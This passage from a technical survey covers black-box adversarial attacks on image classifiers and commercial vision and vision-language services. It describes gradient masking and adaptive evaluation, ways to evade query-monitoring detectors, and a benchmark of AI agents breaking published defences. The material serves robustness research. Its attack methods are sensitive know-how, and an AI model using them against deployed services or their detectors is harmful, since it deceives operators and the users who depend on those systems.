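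### MetaMind, Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST training images to MetaMind, a company that trained networks automatically for its customers. After 36 hours they could query a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, but they couldn't see its weights or architecture. They trained one substitute model from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. Six rounds of data augmentation turned the 100 drawings into 6,400 labelled images.

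The two substitutes classified only 81.20% and 67.00% of the remaining test digits correctly. Yet MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% and 78.72% of the FGSM examples that Papernot and colleagues made with them at ε = 0.3. A substitute can evidently classify poorly and still have gradients useful for attacking the target.

They repeated the attack on digit classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained for them in the same way. With ε = 0.3, the services misclassified these shares of 10,000 FGSM examples:

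| Queries | Substitute | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Neural network | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | Neural network | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | Logistic regression | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | Neural network | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| 6,400 | Logistic regression | 96.43% | 92.05% |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was logistic regression, a softmax classifier without hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues had found in 2014 that such a classifier misclassifies almost every FGSM example. All three services' models also had low accuracy for MNIST, at 92% to 95%, compared with 99.41% for LeNet.

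The substitute attack did worse against another target. *ZOO* (2017) reports a test on the MNIST network from Carlini and Wagner's experiments, using a substitute with the same architecture and a larger ε of 0.4. FGSM examples succeeded in only 40.6% of untargeted attempts and 7.48% of targeted ones. The Carlini–Wagner attack on the same substitute did better at targeted transfer (26.74%) but worse at untargeted transfer (33.3%), probably because its perturbations were smaller. The high success rates of 2016 may therefore be partly due to the models the services had trained.

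### FGSM and JSMA on the substitute

All the attacks on commercial services used FGSM. Papernot and colleagues compared it with JSMA only on a local model, and they modified JSMA to continue until it had changed a fixed number of pixels instead of stopping when the substitute made an error. Changing 56 pixels (7.14%) fooled the target on an average of 14.70% of the examples, and changing 224 pixels (28.57%) raised the average to 55.53%. Brightening each pixel by 0.7 instead of 1 roughly halved the transfer rate.

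FGSM and JSMA were compared at the same total change to the image. FGSM with ε = 0.4 changes every pixel by 0.4, the same total as changing 40% of the pixels by 1. The attacks then transferred about equally well, and each did better with some substitute architectures. But JSMA's main advantage was that it changed few pixels, and it matched FGSM only without that advantage. Changing 40% of the pixels means changing about 314, nearly three times the limit of 112 in the 2015 experiments, above which people often misread the digits. The same total change also allows JSMA a larger L2 distance, up to 17.7 compared with 11.2 for FGSM.

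The substitute also helped against defended models. FGSM failed when Papernot and colleagues applied it directly to distilled networks, but succeeded through a substitute at every temperature they tried, because the substitute wasn't distilled. The results for adversarial training depended on the perturbation size used in training. On a network trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15, a direct FGSM attack with ε = 0.3 succeeded on 10.12% of images and a transferred one on 38.54%, a sign of gradient masking. Training with ε = 0.3 reduced these rates to 0.91% and 1.31%.

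### Estimating gradients from scores

If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can do without a substitute and estimate the target's own gradient. *ZOO* does this one input at a time. The attacker raises input i by a tiny amount h, then lowers it by h, and compares the losses:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is 1 for input i and 0 for all others. The loss f is the Carlini–Wagner margin loss, with the logarithms of the probabilities in place of the logits. These differ from the logits only by an amount that is the same for every class, so the margin doesn't change.

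ZOO needs two queries to estimate each derivative, so estimating one full gradient on Inception v3 would take 536,406 queries. It therefore optimises a 32-by-32-pixel perturbation, enlarged to the size of the photograph, and updates 128 of its values at a time. For difficult images, it moves on to finer perturbations and concentrates on the regions that have changed most, in effect using a rough saliency map. With 192,000 estimated derivatives per image, or about 384,000 queries, the untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of ImageNet photographs. The white-box Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on all the photographs with about a third of the L2 distance. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO nearly matched the white-box attack in both success rate and distance.

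Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, needed far fewer queries because they tested random patterns that cover the whole image. They used natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimisation without derivatives. The attacker draws random patterns u₁ to uₙ and computes

g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ uᵢ · [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)],

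where P is the probability of the target class and σ is a small constant, here 0.001. Patterns that raise the probability count positively in the sum, and patterns that lower it count negatively. PGD then takes a signed step along g. The estimate is crude, but each query tests all the inputs at once, and the attack needs only a direction that tends to help.

On Inception v3, with ε = 0.05 and random target classes, this attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and took a median of 11,550 queries. Ilyas and colleagues also designed versions for APIs that return less:

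- If the API returns only the top class and its score, the attacker starts from a picture of the target class and gradually moves it towards the original while keeping the target class on top. This succeeded on 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries.
- If the API returns only labels, the attacker adds random noise to the image many times and uses the share of noisy copies with the target label as a score. This succeeded on 90% of images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

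They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns only some labels, with scores that aren't probabilities. With ε = 0.1, they made it label a photograph of skiers as "dog" with a score of 91%. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that this example took about 20,000 queries.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, also mention Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's black-box version of JSMA, which uses a local search to find a few influential pixels. According to Ilyas and colleagues, the attack's best result on CIFAR-10 was a 70% success rate with an average of 17,000 queries.

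### Following the boundary with labels alone

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced, begins with an image that already has a wrong label and moves it closer to the original, whereas most attacks begin with the original and move away from it. The starting point is random noise, or a picture of the target class if the attack is targeted. At each step the attacker makes a random change that keeps the distance to the original the same, then a small move towards the original. The attacker keeps the new image if its label is still wrong, and otherwise tries again from the old one.

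The attack adjusts the size of its random steps so that about half of them leave the label wrong. Roughly this share is expected near a flat boundary, where half of all directions lead to each side. A much lower share means the steps are too large and the boundary curves noticeably within them.

On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the Boundary Attack took about 1.2 million queries to converge, although far fewer were enough to make the perturbation almost invisible. Its final perturbations were smaller than those of the Carlini–Wagner attack and slightly larger than DeepFool's. It also worked on distilled networks, because it uses no gradients. Brendel and colleagues then attacked two models from Clarifai, an image-recognition company, one for brands and one for celebrities. They fooled both using only the name each model returned, but most perturbations were much larger than on ImageNet networks,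 and some left visible noise.

The Boundary Attack wastes information, because it learns nothing from a rejected step except to try another. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use every answer. Each round of their attack has three parts:

1. Use a binary search between the current image and the original to find a point almost exactly on the boundary.
2. Try many small random changes u₁ to u_B and estimate the direction that leads into the wrong class as the average of φ(x + δuᵢ) · uᵢ, where φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right.
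3. Step in that direction, and halve the step until the label is wrong.

For example, suppose an image has two inputs and the attacker tries three changes. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) give a wrong label, and (−0.6, 0.8) gives the right one. The attacker adds the first two, subtracts the third and divides by three. This gives (0.67, −0.20), so the best direction mostly increases the first input.

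On CIFAR-10, an untargeted HopSkipJump attack with 1,000 queries found a misclassified image within 8/255 of the original for about 70% of images. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do the same. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median L2 distance was 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. Targeted attacks were much harder, with a median distance of 10.95 even after 20,000 queries.

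### Random search

An attacker who can see a classifier's scores doesn't have to estimate its gradient. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that picks a direction at random from a fixed set of perpendicular directions, then adds it to the image or subtracts it. The method takes fewer than 20 lines of code, and Guo and colleagues also ran it against Google Cloud Vision. But like JSMA, it can't undo a bad choice, because no later direction overlaps with an earlier one.

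*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) searches among square patches instead. The L-infinity version first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which randomly raises or lowers each colour channel by ε. It then repeatedly chooses a random square, sets its change in each colour channel to +ε or −ε, and keeps the result only if the margin falls. The squares shrink as the search goes on. Later squares can overlap earlier ones, so the attack can replace bad choices.

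Square perturbations work well against convolutional networks, whose first layer computes weighted sums over small square windows. A square patch fills more of these windows completely than any other shape with the same number of pixels. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of pixels at scattered positions, the average number of queries the attack needed on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 339.

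With ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the untargeted attack failed on at most 0.3% of images for each of three ImageNet networks. It averaged 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. The median on VGG-16 was one query, so the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images.

Square Attack also found errors that gradient attacks had missed. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist L-infinity changes. Against L2 changes of up to 2.5, the network's accuracy was 36.0% after PGD with 100 restarts, but only 2.4% after one run of Square Attack. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for this reason. Sparse-RS later applied random search to attacks that change few pixels.

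### Making transfer more reliable

Transfer attacks need few or no queries, but targeted ones often fail. In 2016, Liu and colleagues made targeted examples against a group of ImageNet networks, and Ilyas and colleagues report that only 18% of these worked on Clarifai's model. An attack that runs for many steps on one substitute model tends to exploit peculiarities that the target doesn't share, though researchers have three main ways to reduce this problem.

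The first is momentum. The attacker keeps a running total of the gradients,

g_new = μ · g_old + ∇J / |∇J|₁,

and steps along its sign. Here |∇J|₁ is the sum of the absolute derivatives, and μ (mu) controls how much earlier gradients count. Directions that help at many steps add up, and those that help at only one soon fade. Another method is to vary the input, for example by randomly resizing or shifting the image before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation can't depend on exact pixel positions. Attackers also use an ensemble of substitutes and average their losses, which favours changes that fool all of them and so are more likely to fool another model.

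*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) attacks 20 substitute models together and uses the target's answers to a few queries to adjust the weight of each. On 100 images, with changes of at most 12 of the 255 brightness steps, the attack fooled Google Cloud Vision 91% of the time with an average of 2.9 queries. However, the paper counted any change in the top label as a success, and this service often returns overlapping labels. For an altered image of skiers, the top two labels were "dog" and "dog like mammal", and a swap between two such labels would count as a success.

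### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent transfer attacks target vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in words. The substitute for the commercial model is usually an image encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. CLIP, a widely used family of open models from OpenAI, was trained to give similar lists to an image and its caption. The attacker changes a photograph until the encoder gives it a list similar to that of a different picture. If the commercial model processes images in a similar way, it may describe the other picture instead.

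*DarkLLM* (2026) reports how often two earlier attacks of this kind, M-Attack and AnyAttack, made a model's caption match the attacker's target:

| Model | M-Attack | AnyAttack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 34% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42% | 23% |

The newer models were harder to fool, but M-Attack still succeeded on at least about a third of images. The lower success rates may only mean that these models process images less like CLIP does, not that they are more robust.

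An attack is easier if any wrong description will do. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) uses ALBEF, an open vision-language model, as its substitute. It reports success rates of 67.71% on Claude 3.5 and 67.46% on GPT-4o, up from 52.71% and 58.70%. An attack counts as successful if the caption matches the picture less closely than a set threshold, and the rates are averages over many thresholds. These rates aren't comparable with those for targeted attacks.

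The newest commercial models in these studies are Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, the last two in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026). All three had successors by December 2026, so the results may not hold for current models.

Adversarial examples transfer much better when the substitute model is similar to the target. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) measured errors in matching photographs with captions. Examples made on one CLIP model succeeded on another about 84% of the time, even though the two had different architectures. On ALBEF, they succeeded 32.01% of the time when the model had to find the caption for a photograph and 49.91% when it had to find the photograph for a caption.

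*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses captions to decide which parts of an image to alter, and attackers don't need a commercial model to generate them. When captions from BLIP-2, a smaller open model, replaced those from GPT-4o, the attack's success rate fell only from 55.4% to 55.3%.

### Query limits and the detection of repeated queries

Researchers usually allow a query attack a fixed budget. In the definition that *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) uses, a score-based attack fails if it hasn't pushed the margin below zero by the time the budget runs out. Real services impose limits of their own. In 2019, Chen and colleagues noted that Google's service accepted 1,800 requests per minute. A year earlier, Ilyas and colleagues gave Clarifai's price as at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that speed and price, attacking one ImageNet photograph would take roughly:

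| Attack | Output used | Goal | Queries | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | All scores | Untargeted | 384,000 | 3.6 hours | $920 |
| NES | All scores | Targeted | 11,550 | 6 minutes | $28 |
| NES | Top score | Targeted | 49,624 | 28 minutes | $119 |
| NES | Labels | Targeted | 2.7 million | 25 hours | $6,480 |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | Untargeted | 1.2 million | 11 hours | $2,880 |
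| HopSkipJump | Labels | Untargeted | 20,000 | 11 minutes | $48 |
| Square Attack | All scores | Untargeted | 197 | 7 seconds | $0.47 |

The attacks had different goals and distance limits, so the table isn't a ranking. It does suggest that price and speed limits alone would stop few attackers who want to alter one important image, though they would make it expensive to alter thousands. Hiding the scores has a larger effect, multiplying the number of queries NES needed by more than 200.

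A service can also add random noise to its inputs or outputs to make attacks require more queries. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes defences of both kinds. Noise particularly affects methods like ZOO, which compare the scores of two almost identical images, because it can easily be larger than the difference between those scores.

Another defence monitors queries for signs of an attack, since most query attacks send many variations of one image. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) describes several such detectors. One compares the images each account has sent, and another, Blacklight, also checks for images that are too similar. Both can raise false alarms over harmless images, such as successive frames from a security camera. A third flags accounts that send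 many images for which the model's top two classes are almost tied, but by then the attacker may be close to success.

Attackers can also adapt to detectors that compare queries. Papernot and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that an attacker could divide queries among several accounts, which would weaken any detector that examines each account separately. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that the detector Blacklight caught rival label-only attacks 95% to 100% of the time but never detected the paper's new attack. A pure transfer attack leaves these detectors with no related queries to compare, because the attacker can craft the image on substitute models and send the service only the finished version.

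## Defences that hid their gradients, and the tests that followed

An attacker who can see a model's gradients should do at least as well as one who can't. Yet FGSM failed on distilled networks when applied directly but succeeded through a substitute model, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, found errors that PGD had missed. The usual explanation is gradient masking, in which the model still makes errors but its gradients no longer help an attacker find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that most of the new defences at a leading conference depended on gradient masking.

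### Nine defences at one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined every paper accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that argued for white-box robustness without a formal proof. There were nine, including one that proposed a way to detect adversarial examples and not a defence as such. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design instead of emerging during training. They found three kinds:

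- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. The defence may contain a step without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or cause numerical errors, as defensive distillation did.
- Stochastic gradients vary at random, because the defence randomly changes the image or the network each time it runs. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defence that runs a network repeatedly on its own output. If each of 50 rounds halves the derivative, the final one is about 10⁻¹⁵ of its original size.

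The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly:

| Defence | Obfuscation | Dataset | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
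| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Most of these attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.031, or about 8/255. The limit for cascade adversarial training was 0.015, and the attacks on input transformations and Defense-GAN used L2 limits.

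The two forms of adversarial training were the only defences whose reported accuracy Athalye and colleagues couldn't lower. For the cascade version, that accuracy was only 16%, at a perturbation limit where PGD training kept over 70%.

Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce, on the theory that the generator makes only natural digits. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. In practice, the search for the closest image is imperfect and often changed these examples enough that they no longer worked. A second attack succeeded 45% of the time. The defence's remaining protection therefore came from the imperfect search.

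### Recovering a usable gradient

Thermometer encoding was motivated by the hypothesis that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the pixel is above k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually doesn't change the row, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no useful gradient.

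Athalye and colleagues solved this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real network forwards, including the step without a useful derivative, but replaces that step with a similar smooth function when backpropagating. For thermometer encoding, they replaced the jump from 0 to 1 in entry k with the ramp

min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1),

which has a slope of 1 when the pixel x is above k/10 and 0 when it is below. For a pixel of 0.66, the first six entries have a slope of 1. Suppose that the loss has derivatives of 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0, 0.1 and 0.4 with respect to these six entries. The estimated derivative for the pixel is their sum, 0.9, so the attack brightens it.

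The estimate is crude, and attacks that use it often need more steps. But the forward pass still uses the real encoding, so every error the attack finds is a real error of the defended network. Using the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes worked far less well, or not at all. Many other defences clean the image before classifying it, for example by compressing it as a JPEG. The approximation is even simpler for these defences. The cleaned image closely resembles the original, so the attacker computes the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing.

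On CIFAR-10, the defence's designers had reported 50% accuracy at a limit of 0.031 against their own adapted version of PGD. BPDA reduced accuracy to 0% at that limit and to 1% at half of it. The designers had also reported 80% when they combined the encoding with adversarial training. BPDA reduced that to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding, because the network had trained on examples from the designers' weaker attack and had not learned to resist a strong one.

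Randomised defences require a different attack method, expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker computes the gradient for many random draws and follows the average. Ten draws per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Random resizing and padding had kept 32.8% accuracy against its designers' strongest attack, which covered a few fixed resizing patterns. They had called an attack on many more patterns "computationally impossible". Averaging over random patterns reduced the accuracy to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten trials.

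When a defence runs a long computation, the attacker can use BPDA or search over a different variable. For example, if the defence moves every image onto a set of permitted images, the attacker can search within that set. The defence leaves those images unchanged, so the attacker can omit its long computation from the gradient.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is masking its gradients. Each is a case in which an attacker with more options does no better, or even worse, than one with fewer:

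- **One-step attacks beat iterative ones.** An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- **Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** Someone with the weights can always ignore them and run the black-box attack. Thermometer encoding showed this sign before anyone broke it: the adversarially trained version had 80% accuracy against its designers' white-box attack but 67% against examples transferred from another network.
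- **An attack without a distance limit sometimes fails.** Such an attacker could replace the whole image with a picture of something else, so accuracy should fall to zero.
- **Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.** Random noise rarely hits a harmful direction. If trying 100,000 random points works where a gradient search doesn't, the gradients are pointing the wrong way.
- **A larger limit doesn't raise the success rate.** Every perturbation within the smaller limit is also within the larger one.

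The third test is easy to run and still catches problems. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read marks on voting ballots, let attacks change every pixel across its full range. One network kept 16% accuracy against an iterative attack with momentum. The study attributed this to gradient masking and switched to refining a stronger attack.

Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that a defence may mask its gradients without showing any of these signs. They therefore also call for adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. If the defence is then changed, the evaluator needs to design a new adaptive attack.

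### Thirteen defences with adaptive evaluations

Researchers quickly took up this advice. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen defences chosen from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one.

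They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. Their overview links each defence to the changes that made the attack work:

| What the stronger attack did | Defences |
|---|---|
| Attacked the complete defence, or something very close to it | 7 |
| Concentrated on the few components that mattered | 6 |
| Pursued an easier objective, such as a particular target class | 6 |
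| Used a loss that really does rise as the attack gets closer to success | 5 |
| Optimised differently, with more steps or without gradients | 5 |
| Replaced a weak attack used in adversarial training | 3 |

The k-Winners-Take-All defence deliberately masks its gradients. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the margin along a random direction and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1%. The gradient describes only the flat stretch where it is computed. The designers had tested gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and transferred examples, which they considered the strongest black-box attack, but not attacks that query the defended model directly.

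Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each of 100 steps, to smooth out the jumps and find the overall slope. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinarily trained version and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. As with thermometer encoding, adding the defence had made adversarial training less effective.

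Another defence, "The Odds are Odd", failed because of the attack's goal. The defence adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits change in an unusual way. PGD makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong class, and noise sharply reduces that confidence. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just across the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the prediction. Both attacks therefore trigger the detector, and its designers reported catching 71.4% of attacks.

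Ordinary images are neither so confident nor so close to a boundary, so Tramèr and colleagues imitated one. They picked an unaltered image x_t of another class and used PGD to minimise

|z(x′) − z(x_t)|²,

where z stands for the logits and x′ for the altered image. The network misclassified every altered image, and the detector caught only 17% of them, or 10% in a more expensive version with ten kinds of noise. After Tramèr and colleagues also averaged this objective over the noise, it caught none. The designers had tried averaging too, but they had applied it to the usual PGD objective, which still produced overconfident examples.

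Some defences failed for more mundane reasons. One ended by computing log(exp(y)), which equals y but made the gradients numerically unstable, and attacks succeeded once that step was removed. Another, a classifier built from generative models, gave such variable answers that it misclassified unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier got it wrong. Its paper had also reported that accuracy on MNIST stayed above zero under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.5, although a change of that size can turn any digit grey.

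Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A month later, Croce and Hein published an automatic test anyway, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). AutoAttack doesn't replace adaptive attacks, but it sets a minimum standard that is the same for everyone. It has no settings to choose, so the designers of a defence can't weaken it by picking a poor step size. It runs four attacks:

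1. APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD with a rescaled margin loss.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack that, like DeepFool, moves towards a linear approximation of the boundary.
4. Square Attack.

To explore the allowed region, APGD starts with steps of twice the limit ε, which are large enough to cross it. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After halving, it returns to the best image found so far and refines it with the smaller steps.

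The second loss avoids the vanishing gradients that made defensive distillation look strong. It divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, and reverses the sign. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, where the first class is correct, this gives −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5.

AutoAttack includes Square Attack for defences whose gradients mislead the other three attacks, however their steps are chosen. Croce and Hein found classifiers on which some of the four attacks failed badly, but at least one attack worked well on each of these classifiers. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining attacks helps even when their success rates are similar, because they often succeed on different images. For example, two attacks that each fool a model on half of the images could together fool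 it on all of them.

*RobustBench* (2020) made AutoAttack the basis of a public leaderboard. A model can enter only if its gradients are generally not zero, it always gives the same answer for the same image, and it doesn't run an optimisation loop while classifying. These conditions closely match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients. Standard attacks can't reliably measure the robustness of a model that breaks one of them, though the model may still be robust. In 2026, Bunzel still described the leaderboard as the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

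When the test is fixed, researchers who know the four attacks may keep designs that happen to defeat them, whether or not the models are more robust. The entry conditions reduce this risk of overfitting but don't remove it. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong gradient masking in fully differentiable networks, with no rounding or compression. In the same study, ordinary PGD could fail against randomised ensembles, but AutoAttack was very effective, so randomness alone doesn't always defeat the standard test.

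*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that RobustBench lists each defence's best known accuracy alongside its AutoAttack result. This is the leaderboard's main safeguard, because a stronger attack can then correct the record, but it works only if someone builds one. Researchers still design attacks for particular defences. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), for example, targets models that add dummy classes as a safe destination for adversarial examples.

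### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The defence in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (August 2024) shows how far AutoAttack can overstate robustness. It stacks noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and classifies them from many layers of one network. A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores so that a few layers fooled by an attack can't decide the outcome. It subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, and takes a middling score for each class, the third-highest in the released code.

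The results seemed to offer an alternative to adversarial training, with over 90% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and a claimed 72% robust accuracy. The gradients also looked meaningful and usable. An attack that started from a blank image and aimed at a class such as "cat" produced catlike features, as earlier researchers had seen with robust models.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and found two signs of gradient masking. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, and averaging over the defence's randomness removed most of them. The second sign came from a test by Zimmermann and colleagues, which retrains the model's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. An effective attack should always find one, but the original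 evaluation's attack did so only 60% of the time.

Their own attack combined familiar techniques. The results cover 100 images from each dataset, with a limit of 8/255, and each row below plain PGD adds to the one before:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from a copy that averages its layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
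| Averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax with a simple average made the largest difference of the steps added to PGD, on both datasets. Adversarial examples made against that version also fooled the real defence, so CrossMax had mainly been hiding the gradients. The defence's randomness would also make it ineligible for RobustBench, and its AutoAttack score would be considered unreliable under the leaderboard's rules for the same reason.

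The attackers also made a serious mistake. The first version of their report, from November 2024, reported robust accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds and measured the limit on each round's changes from the previous round's result instead of the original image. The largest total change was 8/255 after one round, was about 31/255 after four, and could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, and now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

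Fort reports a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, against a correctly limited attack. He also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. When a lecture audience chose from a short list of classes, most picked the same labels as the model, calling an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain. Two images are weak evidence, but people also struggled with some of the altered images that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best adversarially trained network.

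### AI agents as attackers

Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in a position paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), that progress has been slow even on "toy" problems such as small changes to images, and that careless evaluations have often held it back. Episodes like this one support their complaint. Research has since moved to large language models, where the problems are less clearly defined and harder to solve. Image attacks have a precise test of success, so Fort could prove his point by measuring pixels, but no comparable measurement settles whether a harmful reply from a chatbot counts as a successful attack.

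This precision makes image defences a convenient test for AI agents. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language models the code of published defences and asked them to produce 1,000 adversarial images for each. An agent breaks a defence if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images, while staying within the usual limits on pixel changes (8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 0.3 on MNIST).

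Carlini and colleagues searched over 600,000 papers for defences and narrowed them down to 211 varied ones with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, even after a few hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course. These use similar ideas but have short, clean code. Their agent runs the defended model, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM to check that the gradient is useful, and then extends the attack to PGD.

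The March 2025 paper tested the two Claude Sonnet models below. In the version published in July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added newer results:

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences, so clean exercises are evidently a poor guide to performance on research code. A successful attack doesn't prove that the original defence is broken, because Carlini and colleagues may have used poor settings or simplified versions of some defences.

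With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable, attacked 13 with FGSM and broke 11 with PGD. Much of the difficulty came from ordinary software problems. None of the models tested in March broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. Other failures involved gradients, as when the model got around a step without a derivative by using a made-up gradient that only added up the pixels. The model never found the right fix for defences whose obfuscated gradients FGSM could follow but PGD could not exploit.

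These attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in March 2025, cheap enough to run on every new defence before publication. Current agents would probably score higher, because the models tested were several generations old by December 2026.

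## Attacks that change only a few pixels

JSMA changed about three times as many pixels as necessary on small images, and its search over pairs of pixels was too slow for large photographs. Later L0 attacks also tried to change as few pixels as possible, but most replaced JSMA's search. They differ mainly in how much they rely on gradients to choose the pixels.

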